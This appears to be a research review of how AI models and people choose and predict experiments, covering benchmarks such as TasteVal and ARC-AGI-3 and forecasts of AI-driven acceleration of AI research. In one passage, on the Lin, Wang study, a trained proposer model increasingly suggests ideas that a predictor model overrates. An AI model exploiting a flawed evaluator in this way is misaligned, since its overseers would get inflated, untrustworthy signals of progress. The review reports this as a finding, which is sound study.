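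People ran an average of 9.6 tests on the "all" machine. Those who succeeded averaged 11.2, so those who failed must have averaged only about six and seem to have stopped too early.

With four objects and two kinds of rule, there are 32 possible explanations, or 5 bits of uncertainty. Someone who knew all 32 could finish in about five well-chosen tests. People and GPT-5 both used about twice as many, though the people did not learn until after testing that there were only two kinds of rule.

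Another group watched the tests that the first group had chosen. Both groups saw the same evidence, but only 45% of the watchers identified the right objects on the "all" machine, compared with 69% of those who had chosen the tests. People evidently learn more from a test when it addresses a question they already had.

Jhaveri and colleagues tried their "opposites" instruction on a harder version of this task, with up to eight objects. Averaged over five set-ups with thinking, the instruction raised success from 52% to 62%, but successful games took more tests (13.6, up from 11.4).

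### Choosing questions by expected information gain

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (October 2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, turned the Battleship task into a full game. One player, the captain, could fire up to 40 shots and ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner who could see the ships. Forty-two people played 126 games, and three language models played the captain on the same boards.

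GPT-5 and the human players asked about eight questions per game. The weaker models, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, asked 14 or 15 and did much worse. On a score from 0 to 1 for hitting ships and avoiding water, GPT-5 got 0.72 and Llama 0.37. Of these results, this is the clearest example of a stronger model doing better with fewer questions. Almost a fifth of Llama's questions could not have given it any new information. But human pairs who asked more questions tended to score higher.

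Grand and colleagues then had each model propose up to ten questions, and a program picked the one with the highest expected information gain. This almost eliminated useless questions, but it raised the weaker models' scores by less than 0.03. Like the children with BigTrak, Llama was getting useful answers but couldn't use them. Its score rose to 0.76 only when the program also kept track of which boards were still possible, chose the shots, and decided when to ask and when to fire. With this help, Llama beat GPT-5 in 67% of comparisons at about 1% of the cost.

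*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) divides the work similarly. A language model proposes a few experiments and a program scores them. In a simulated shop, this combination asked more informative questions than a language model alone and was more likely to find the product the customer wanted.

### Exploring worlds with unknown rules

In October 2025, *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues) compared 517 people with five models, including o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 43 small simulated grid worlds. The worlds had no list of hypotheses or questions. Players explored them for as long as they liked, and then had to predict hidden parts of the grid, notice a changed rule or reach a goal.

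People did better in all three kinds of test, although the "human" score was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, not the average. People often reset the world and repeated much the same actions, which is a way of holding conditions constant, whereas Claude never reset the world in 31 of the 43 worlds. The models also rarely chose to do nothing and watch what changed by itself. Even when models identified new evidence that contradicted a rule they had learned, they often kept using the rule.

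By August 2026, models were much better at such games. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink et al., 2026) contains 70 new text games with hidden rules and goals, 49 of which are private. At least one person solved each game on their first attempt. Claude Opus 5 won 50 games and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18. Gemini won 69 when given the rules, so its main difficulty was discovering them.

Gemini lost most of the games, but on the levels that both it and people had beaten, it took 46 steps per level and people took 49, a difference that could be due to chance. Comparing only these levels avoids the problem of weak players succeeding only on easy puzzles.

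### Fewer actions than people

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games that score players on how many actions they need. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal. The score for a level depends on the square of the player's efficiency relative to a human baseline, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%.

In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Later results from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, show how quickly this changed:

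| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, and most people who tried some of the games didn't finish them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that only two of 12 people finished one game. The baseline on the hardest levels therefore probably comes from better-than-average players, which makes the result more impressive.

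Part of the improvement came from memory. Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could keep only its written notes, and 99.9% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning. Neither set-up gave it extra information about the games.

Some of a player's actions are experiments, but others carry out a plan once she understands the rules, and a good planner needs fewer of these. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published in September, shows some of the difference between the two. It describes software that has a model write its theory of the game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan ahead. With this software, Claude Fable 5 completed all 25 public games using 57% of the human total of actions.

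Zeng and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. The full version scored 72.9%. Without the check against past results it scored 62.3%, and without the planner 59.2%. On one level, the version without a planner took 233 actions to finish, while the full version took 65. The extra actions had little to do with discovering the rules, because the version without a planner started the level with a program that correctly predicted all 252 moves recorded until then.

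DiG-bench doesn't reward short solutions, so it is a better test of discovery. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on its 21 public games at medium reasoning effort. It won 11 games by itself and 19 with their software, which also reduced the lives it lost from 96 to 34. When a result contradicted its theory, Astra with the software more systematically ran tests to distinguish the remaining explanations. At maximum effort, Astra won 19 games by itself, so more thinking before each move achieved much the same as the software.

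All these late-2026 results come from games that report the outcome of every move correctly. A model that drops its theory after one contradiction does well in such games, but in a laboratory where four experiments in ten fail, it would often be wrong to drop it so soon.

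## How well AI systems choose and predict machine-learning experiments

Training a machine-learning model twice, changing only the random numbers it starts from, usually gives slightly different scores. A small improvement may therefore be luck, which was never a problem in the games just described. Each experiment can also take hours on an expensive chip. Jaffe and Sherburn used experiments of this kind in TasteVal, their test comparing AI systems with human experts.

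### How TasteVal works

Jaffe and Sherburn keep TasteVal's eight tasks secret, but they published a similar one as an example. In the example, the researcher has about 5 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages, and chooses 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score depends on how well the trained model predicts good-quality text in all nine languages. A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share, with no filtering. This requires repeating the Zulu text more than four times, because there are only 12 million tokens of it. Later experiments could test whether repeating the Zulu text less or removing spam helps.

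The person or AI system taking the test only describes experiments in words, so that coding ability doesn't affect the comparison. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results without interpreting them. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip, not counting thinking time.

Jaffe and Sherburn paid 24 domain experts to read up on their task for 4 to 16 hours before attempting it. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. Each model made six attempts per task, and all six counted. The test therefore compares a model's typical attempt with the best of about three experts' attempts, which favors the experts.

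### Calculating the compute multiplier

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker one. They count the weaker attempt's whole budget, and the stronger attempt's computing time up to the moment it first reached that score. In their example, an expert ends with a score of 1.0 after 40 hours, while a model reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and ends with 1.5. The model's compute multiplier is:

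40 / 20 = 2

They then take the geometric mean over attempts and tasks, so a 2 and a 0.5 cancel out. If a model is far from human level, they first compare it with another model and then convert the result to the human scale.

The calculation can turn a tiny difference in score into a large difference in compute. Suppose an expert and a model both stop improving after 20 hours. If the model ends slightly ahead, the expert counts as having needed 40 hours and the model gets a multiplier of about 2, but if it ends slightly behind, it gets about 0.5. Averaging removes some of this noise, but much of it remains with only eight tasks.

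### Results for models and experts

The table gives each model's result at its main setting. A final score of 1 matches the best expert's performance, and 0 matches that of a deliberately weak solution.

| | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score | Experiments proposed per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
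| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22 |
| **Best human experts** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **49** |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.59 (0.33–1.49) | 0.89 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 (0.27–0.95) | 0.75 | 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 (0.24–1.11) | 0.84 | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.45 (0.31–0.71) | 0.89 | 30 |
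| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 (0.24–0.85) | 0.78 | 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 (0.12–0.37) | 0.60 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 (0.05–0.24) | 0.37 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.09 (0.04–0.19) | 0.23 | 50 |
| o3 | 0.08 (0.04–0.16) | 0.43 | 33 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 (0.02–0.23) | 0.29 | 58 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |

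GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B did even worse, at 0.01. Opus 5.5 matched the best experts with less than half the computing time, and it is the only model in the table whose interval is entirely above 1.

Its final score was only 14% better than the experts'. Improvements get harder to find as an attempt goes on, so an attempt that ends slightly ahead of another may have passed the other's final score many hours earlier. This may also be why the two measures have grown at different speeds. The best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Their final scores have doubled about every 15 months, with no clear acceleration.

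The experts proposed twice as many experiments as Opus 5.5, but everyone had the same computing budget. The experts' average experiment used about 0.9 hours of computing and Opus 5.5's used about 1.7, excluding proposals that the test's automatic checks rejected. Jaffe and Sherburn report that Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment, while the humans usually changed one thing at a time. As in the memory study, the number of experiments partly reflects their size. It is also a poor guide to skill, since o1 proposed as few as Opus 5.5 and was one of the worst researchers in the table.

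The experts were better at telling a real improvement from a lucky one. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different random numbers.

Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 when it was set to think briefly to 0.97 at a medium setting and 1.29 at the maximum. Its training was the same each time, so the improvement probably came from choosing or interpreting experiments better rather than from knowing more. Some of it could still come from knowledge, because the models had internet access and a model that thinks longer can look up more.

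Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the AI systems' final solutions for originality. Neither these nor the experts' solutions contained a wholly new component. TasteVal mostly measures skill in using known methods.

Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the tasks are easier than most AI research in several ways. The tasks fit on one chip, have a quick and reliable score, and leave out the choice of problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts, who never tried this version, might have done worse too. However, an attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, so models would probably do better with equal spending.

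### Predicting a result instead of running the experiment

A researcher who can foresee a result doesn't need to run the experiment. If she is 99% sure that a change will make the score worse, finding out whether it does gives her only 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit if she thinks both outcomes are equally likely.

Jaffe and Sherburn had each model predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of their tasks. For each prediction, the model read a description of the experiment, along with the earlier experiments in the same attempt and their scores. An error of 1 means the prediction was wrong by as much as scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.61, and repeating the best score so far gives 0.56. Even a perfect forecaster couldn't get below about 0.21, because identical runs get different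 scores.

The best models' error in predicting scores is about halfway between 0.61 and 0.21. This error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, far more slowly than the compute multiplier has risen, so better prediction is unlikely to explain most of the models' recent progress.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models to predict the effects of 288 ideas on eight small machine-learning problems. Three of the five had also proposed the ideas, aiming to improve the score with half of them and to worsen it with the other half. The predictor saw the existing code, its score, the idea and the exact change to the code. After removing 19 ideas, mostly because of failed runs, Bansal and colleagues got these results:

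| | Share of variation explained (R²) | Direction right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

Predictions with an R² of 0.49, like Opus 5.5's, can save many experiments. If the effects of ideas follow a bell curve, the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest will on average beat the average idea by 70% (√0.49) as much as the best idea does. For someone with 20 ideas, running only Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea would be about as good as running six at random and keeping the best. Running Kimi K3's top-ranked idea would be as good as two or three random tries. Real savings may be smaller, because it is easier to tell good ideas from deliberately bad ones than to rank ideas that someone sincerely expects to work.

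Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, since Opus 5.5 predicted a change of only about 1.2 units when the real change was 2. But any forecaster who is unsure should predict closer to the average, and will then underestimate the largest changes. By their figures, each extra unit of change that Opus 5.5 predicted went with only about 0.8 units of real change (0.49 / 0.61), so its predictions were, if anything, slightly too extreme.

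### Why the prediction studies disagree

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models an easier task, picking which of two ideas from a published paper had done better on most of the paper's tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It got 77% of 1,585 new pairs right. Without the training, GPT-4.1 and other models scored around 50%, about what guessing would get.

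That description is a little unfair. The researchers asked each question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and gave the model credit only if both answers were right. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%.

They also gave 45 of the pairs to 25 experts, five for each topic. The experts' majority vote was right on 49% of the pairs, compared with 64% for the trained system. That gap is only seven pairs, so it could be due to chance. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, raised the human score to 60%. The experts agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would produce. Their individual answers matched the majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for groups of five people guessing at random. However, they spent about nine minutes on each pair, and a researcher deciding how to spend a month would think for longer.

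*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reported less encouraging results for predicting the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Fifteen models got between 14% and 26% right, and experts got about 20%. Most of the experts had doctorates, and all answered questions in their own specialities.

SciPredict's percentages should be compared with a lower chance score than the 50% expected from guessing between two ideas. In SciPredict, 60% of the questions needed a number or a written answer, so someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and got the rest wrong would score only 10% to 13%.

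The studies also gave models different amounts of help. Wen and colleagues trained theirs on past outcomes, which seems to matter a great deal. *MLE-World* (2026) describes another predictor trained on past runs, which matched the real output of 77.9% of new machine-learning programs, compared with 41.1% for the best model without this training. Bansal and colleagues provided the full code, and Jaffe and Sherburn provided earlier results from the same attempt. SciPredict's models had neither training on similar outcomes nor earlier results, but background notes written by experts raised their accuracy by about three percentage points.

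SciPredict's newest models, from the generation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were also about a year older than the best ones in Bansal and colleagues' study. Newer models might do better in the natural sciences, but the machine-learning results don't guarantee it.

SciPredict's most useful finding for planning experiments is that experts could tell which outcomes they could predict, while the models could not. Both rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

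Suppose a laboratory has 100 planned experiments and wants to skip the ten whose results are easiest to predict. If experts choose ten from those they gave their highest rating, they should be wrong about two, while a model with 20% accuracy at every rating would be wrong about eight. Two forecasters with the same overall accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how many experiments they allow the laboratory to safely skip.

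Predictions also need regular checking against real experiments. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. Testing 25,600 proposals with real training runs would have taken more than a million hours on the latest chips, so they used another model's predictions. As training went on, the proposer increasingly suggested ideas that the predictor overrated, and a predictor that relied only on its original records became worse than random at ranking proposals. Running some of the highest-rated proposals and adding the results to the predictor's records largely prevented this. The trained proposer then made better proposals than GPT-6-sol, a much stronger general model.

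### Choosing the next step in real research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test based on its own researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. Anthropic found 129 moments where a researcher took a direction that turned out badly before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

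Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. Anthropic points out that this isn't a fair contest, because it deliberately picked moments where the human could have done better. If two equally good researchers were compared only at moments chosen because the first made a mistake, the second would usually look better.

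Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the human's next move was already strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time, so the judge didn't always prefer Claude's answer. If 64% and 20% are typical win rates against detours and strong moves, Mythos Preview would beat the human more than half the time overall only if at least two-thirds of human moves were detours.

The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because every model was tested on the same moments. A Claude judge might still favour the way newer Claude models write or reason. Nobody carried out the suggested steps, so the judge had to predict how they would have turned out.

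Laboratory biology seems harder for current models. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided, though its choice may not always have been the best one. The agents were good at interpreting the earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge but, like many of the BigTrak students, had not thought to use it.

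### Judging proposals without running them

Other tests measure judgement without any experiments. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a model, discuss their disagreements in pairs and score the proposals again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were far apart and about which the researchers felt confident. They estimate that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and most models were close to 50%.

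The gap shows that models don't share these researchers' preferences, which may not mean that the models' judgement is worse. Nobody carried out the proposals, and Wen and colleagues' study shows that confident specialists can be poor at predicting what will work. Jaffe and Sherburn make the related point that TastyBench and similar tests are retrospective, because they rank finished papers. TastyBench ranks them by how quickly they gathered citations, and a paper can be cited because its authors are famous or its topic is fashionable.

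Some evidence suggests that models are weaker at choosing questions than at designing studies to answer them. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by models with what researchers went on to publish. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but were much worse at matching their specific approaches. But a proposal could still be good even if nobody published it.

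Claude Opus 5 did no better than chance on TASTE but roughly matched the best human experts on TasteVal. The tests cover different subjects, and TASTE measures agreement while TasteVal measures results. TasteVal also lets a researcher change course after an idea fails, so a model whose initial guesses are unreliable can still do well if it learns quickly from the results.

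## The argument that stronger AI researchers would need fewer experiments

AI systems that took over AI research would have to wait for the same scarce chips as human researchers do now. Some forecasters think this would hold them back much less than it seems, for reasons that come down to four steps:

1. The pace of AI research is the number of experiments multiplied by what researchers gain from each one.
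2. The best human researchers gain much more from each experiment than ordinary researchers do.
3. AI systems will come to gain more than the best humans.
4. A shortage of chips will therefore slow AI research less than a count of experiments suggests.

### More researchers on the same chips

Economists have a formula for what happens when one input grows and another stays fixed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

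Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is computing power, and L is the labour of researchers, human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily labour can replace computing power. If ρ is below zero, extra labour helps less and less, and the pace can never exceed K × 2^(−1/ρ). The table gives the pace as labour grows and computing power stays fixed.

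| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |

Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, have pointed to an estimate of about −0.4 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. If the same figure held for AI research, even an unlimited number of extra researchers would make it less than six times as fast.

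Research taste is a separate multiplier. If T is how much researchers gain from each experiment, compared with today, the pace is T × Y. A T of 3 triples every number in the table, including the ceilings. This has the same effect as tripling the number of chips once labour is plentiful, and a larger effect while labour is scarce. So progress could be fast even if ρ is well below zero, provided T can grow.

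### Whether ideas have to be tried at scale

Sceptics argue that machine learning is an empirical subject. Nobody can work out in advance which ideas will succeed, so someone has to run the experiments. They also argue that better planning saves only a limited amount of computing power, and that new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Forethought gives several reasons for thinking that ρ is closer to zero in AI research than in manufacturing. The economic estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold increase is a guess. They cover extra workers, but not smarter or faster ones. The estimates also tend to be closer to zero over longer periods, when businesses have time to reorganise. Finally, research needs experiments more than computing power as such. If algorithms become twice as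 efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and those models keep growing. Forethought answers that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms kept improving at the same rate. This is a good answer, but the number of people working on algorithms also grew greatly over that period, which could have made up for the lack of large experiments.

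Forethought also finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, because unlimited superhuman researchers could have better ideas, run smaller experiments and stop them early. This is less convincing, because the dispute is about how much those things would help. Most of them are also improvements in T, so they are little evidence about ρ.

Forethought settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, and says the exact value makes little difference early on. In the table, though, the results for −0.2 and 0 already differ threefold when labour has grown a thousandfold. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

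Forethought's March 2024 interviews with five AI researchers provide a rough check. The researchers imagined that each employee at their company had 30 digital copies with the same skills, thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times the labour. They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. In the formula, those guesses correspond to a ρ from −1 to about −0.07, which is hardly narrower than the range economists give for other industries.

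*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) reports that five people guessed a speed-up of about fivefold on average, which fits the ρ of −0.4 from manufacturing. But the question covered all AI progress, and Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of that to larger training runs, so they double the answer to get the effect on software. A tenfold speed-up fits a ρ of −0.2. The guesses are therefore compatible with either side of the argument, depending on how one reads the question.

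The interviewees also gave examples of ideas whose value small experiments would not have shown. One researcher said that training a model on human feedback might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Someone who tested it only on the small models might have dropped one of the most useful methods in the field. Better judgement could help a researcher pick the smallest model on which the idea might work, but she would still need that model to test it.

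### How much better the best researchers are

*Takeoff Forecast* is part of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass humans. Between November 2024 and March 2025, *Takeoff Forecast* surveyed eight of its authors' friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They were asked how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. For choosing and interpreting experiments, excluding engineering, it was 3.25 times.

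Eight acquaintances of the forecasters gave these opinions about a hypothetical company. Working at 3.25 times the pace is also a larger gain than it looks. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess, partly from two informal polls, that researchers at a leading company would work at 40% of their current speed with a tenth of the computing power. If so, achieving the same gain through computing power alone would take about 19 times as much of it.

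Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite the high pay of top researchers. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) explains why pay is a poor guide to T. The best-paid researchers earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, but even a small advantage is worth a lot of money when a billion people use the product and the company can't get the same advantage by hiring more people. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they get the same two insights. The superstar may therefore be worth a fortune even though their T is only 1.5 times as high.

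The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, later built a more detailed model. It assumes that a researcher better than 99.9% of researchers has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, and that each standard deviation of ability multiplies taste by the same factor. The project surveyed 12 people and found that this factor was about the same near the top as across the whole upper half, though its members put little weight on so small a survey. If the pattern continued, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 45 times the median researcher's taste. No human has been that far above the median, so the survey can't show whether the pattern continues.

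The studies of scientists don't supply a better number, because they mostly compare professionals with students, while the forecasts depend on how the best professional compares with an ordinary one.

### What would make the advantage level off

In 2024, AI researchers expected research taste to be among the last things AI would learn. All eight interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected automation over the next five years to centre on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Two years later, the best model matched the best experts on small machine-learning tasks using less than half the computing time. Models still do worse than researchers at predicting which proposals other researchers will prefer, but Anthropic thinks future models could close that gap.

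So the third step already holds for some tasks, but the size of the lead matters too. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess about working with fewer chips, a model that needs 2.3 times less computing power makes research only about 1.4 times as fast. The figure would be closer to 2.3 if labour were plentiful.

Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than the best humans. They argue that human ability shows no sign of leveling off at the top, and that it would be a coincidence if the best person alive were also close to the limit. This is a reason to expect some room above the best humans, but it isn't evidence of how much. They call part of their reasoning highly speculative.

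There are limits that no researcher can get around. Since an experiment with two possible outcomes yields at most one bit on average, someone who already gets a quarter of a bit from each could improve at most fourfold by choosing better ones. (A training run does reveal more than success or failure, so this limit may be far away.)

Random variation also limits how far researchers can reduce the number of runs, and one of Forethought's interviewees thought this limit was already close. If a new training method improves the score by one standard deviation of the variation between identical runs, a researcher needs about 16 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Even exceptional skill at choosing which method to test would not reduce that number, but a less noisy measure would, as would knowing beforehand that the method is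 likely to work.

The supply of good experiments also matters, and another interviewee suggested that a few are worth far more than the rest. For example, one of 100 possible experiments might be worth 100 points and the others 1 point each. The table compares someone who always picks the best experiment with someone who picks at random.

| Experiments run | Perfect choice | Random choice, on average | Advantage |
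|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 50 times |
| 10 | 109 | 20 | 5.5 times |
| 50 | 149 | 100 | 1.5 times |
| 100 | 199 | 199 | None |

Taste in choosing experiments helps most when researchers can run only a small share of the experiments they might try. A very fast AI workforce could quickly run the best ones, and its advantage would then shrink unless the results suggested equally good new experiments. This is a problem for the first step, which treats the number of experiments and the gain from each as independent.

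### Taste that goes out of date

Oliver Sourbut, who has written about experimentation in AI, argues that researchers learn which experiments are promising in a particular field mainly by running experiments in it, though some principles of good exploration apply everywhere. He therefore objects to treating taste as a general ability that rises with intelligence. In *Research is exploration*, a comment on the AI Futures Project's model, he adds that accumulated taste loses value as the field changes, so intuitions formed on last year's models may be wrong about next year's. For the same reason, an AI that absorbed every textbook and interviewed every expert would get only a limited, one-time benefit.

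If he is right, a researcher who makes the same progress with a third of the experiments also has only a third as many chances to update her research taste, while her field changes just as much. She would have to learn more from each experiment to keep up.

The memory study only partly supports Sourbut, because the professors' general skills carried over to an unfamiliar area. AI systems can also renew their taste in a way people can't, by passing what one copy learns from an experiment to all the others. Researchers could measure how quickly taste loses its value, for example by testing whether a model trained on one year's experimental results can predict the next year's.

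### From taste to forecasts

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Project's later model, in which the speed of an "intelligence explosion" depends largely on how fast taste improves relative to how fast ideas become harder to find. Suppose each doubling of AI software's efficiency means that the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research effort. If taste also doubles in the meantime, the next doubling takes only 75% as long (1.5 / 2), and progress accelerates even without more chips or better coding. If taste rises by only 20%, the next doubling takes 25% longer (1.5 / 1.2), and progress slows down. The project says that only some of the model's numbers are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

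Rapid progress doesn't depend entirely on superhuman taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out superhuman taste and still predicts that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032, if computing power and algorithms keep improving at their current rates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, chose conservative assumptions.

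In November 2026 METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

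Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's figures that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November. Based on a simple extrapolation of research taste, they now expect AI to be as good as the best human researchers by July or September 2027. Among the model's simulations that match the 1.7 estimate, the median date is February 2027.

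This is only indirect evidence about taste. In the median matching simulation, AI had a median researcher's taste in September 2026, but that figure is inferred from the overall pace. Faster coding and less taste could have produced the same speed-up.

A pace of 1.7 doesn't settle the argument about chips either, because it is below every ceiling in the first table. With taste unchanged, reaching that pace would take about 3 times the labour if ρ were 0 and nearly 6 times if ρ were −1, so we can't tell these values of ρ apart without knowing how much labour AI has added. Lifland and colleagues have employees' estimates of the added labour, but warn that the estimates may be too high. A sixfold speed-up on the same chips would be more informative, because ρ could then be −0.4 only if taste had also improved.
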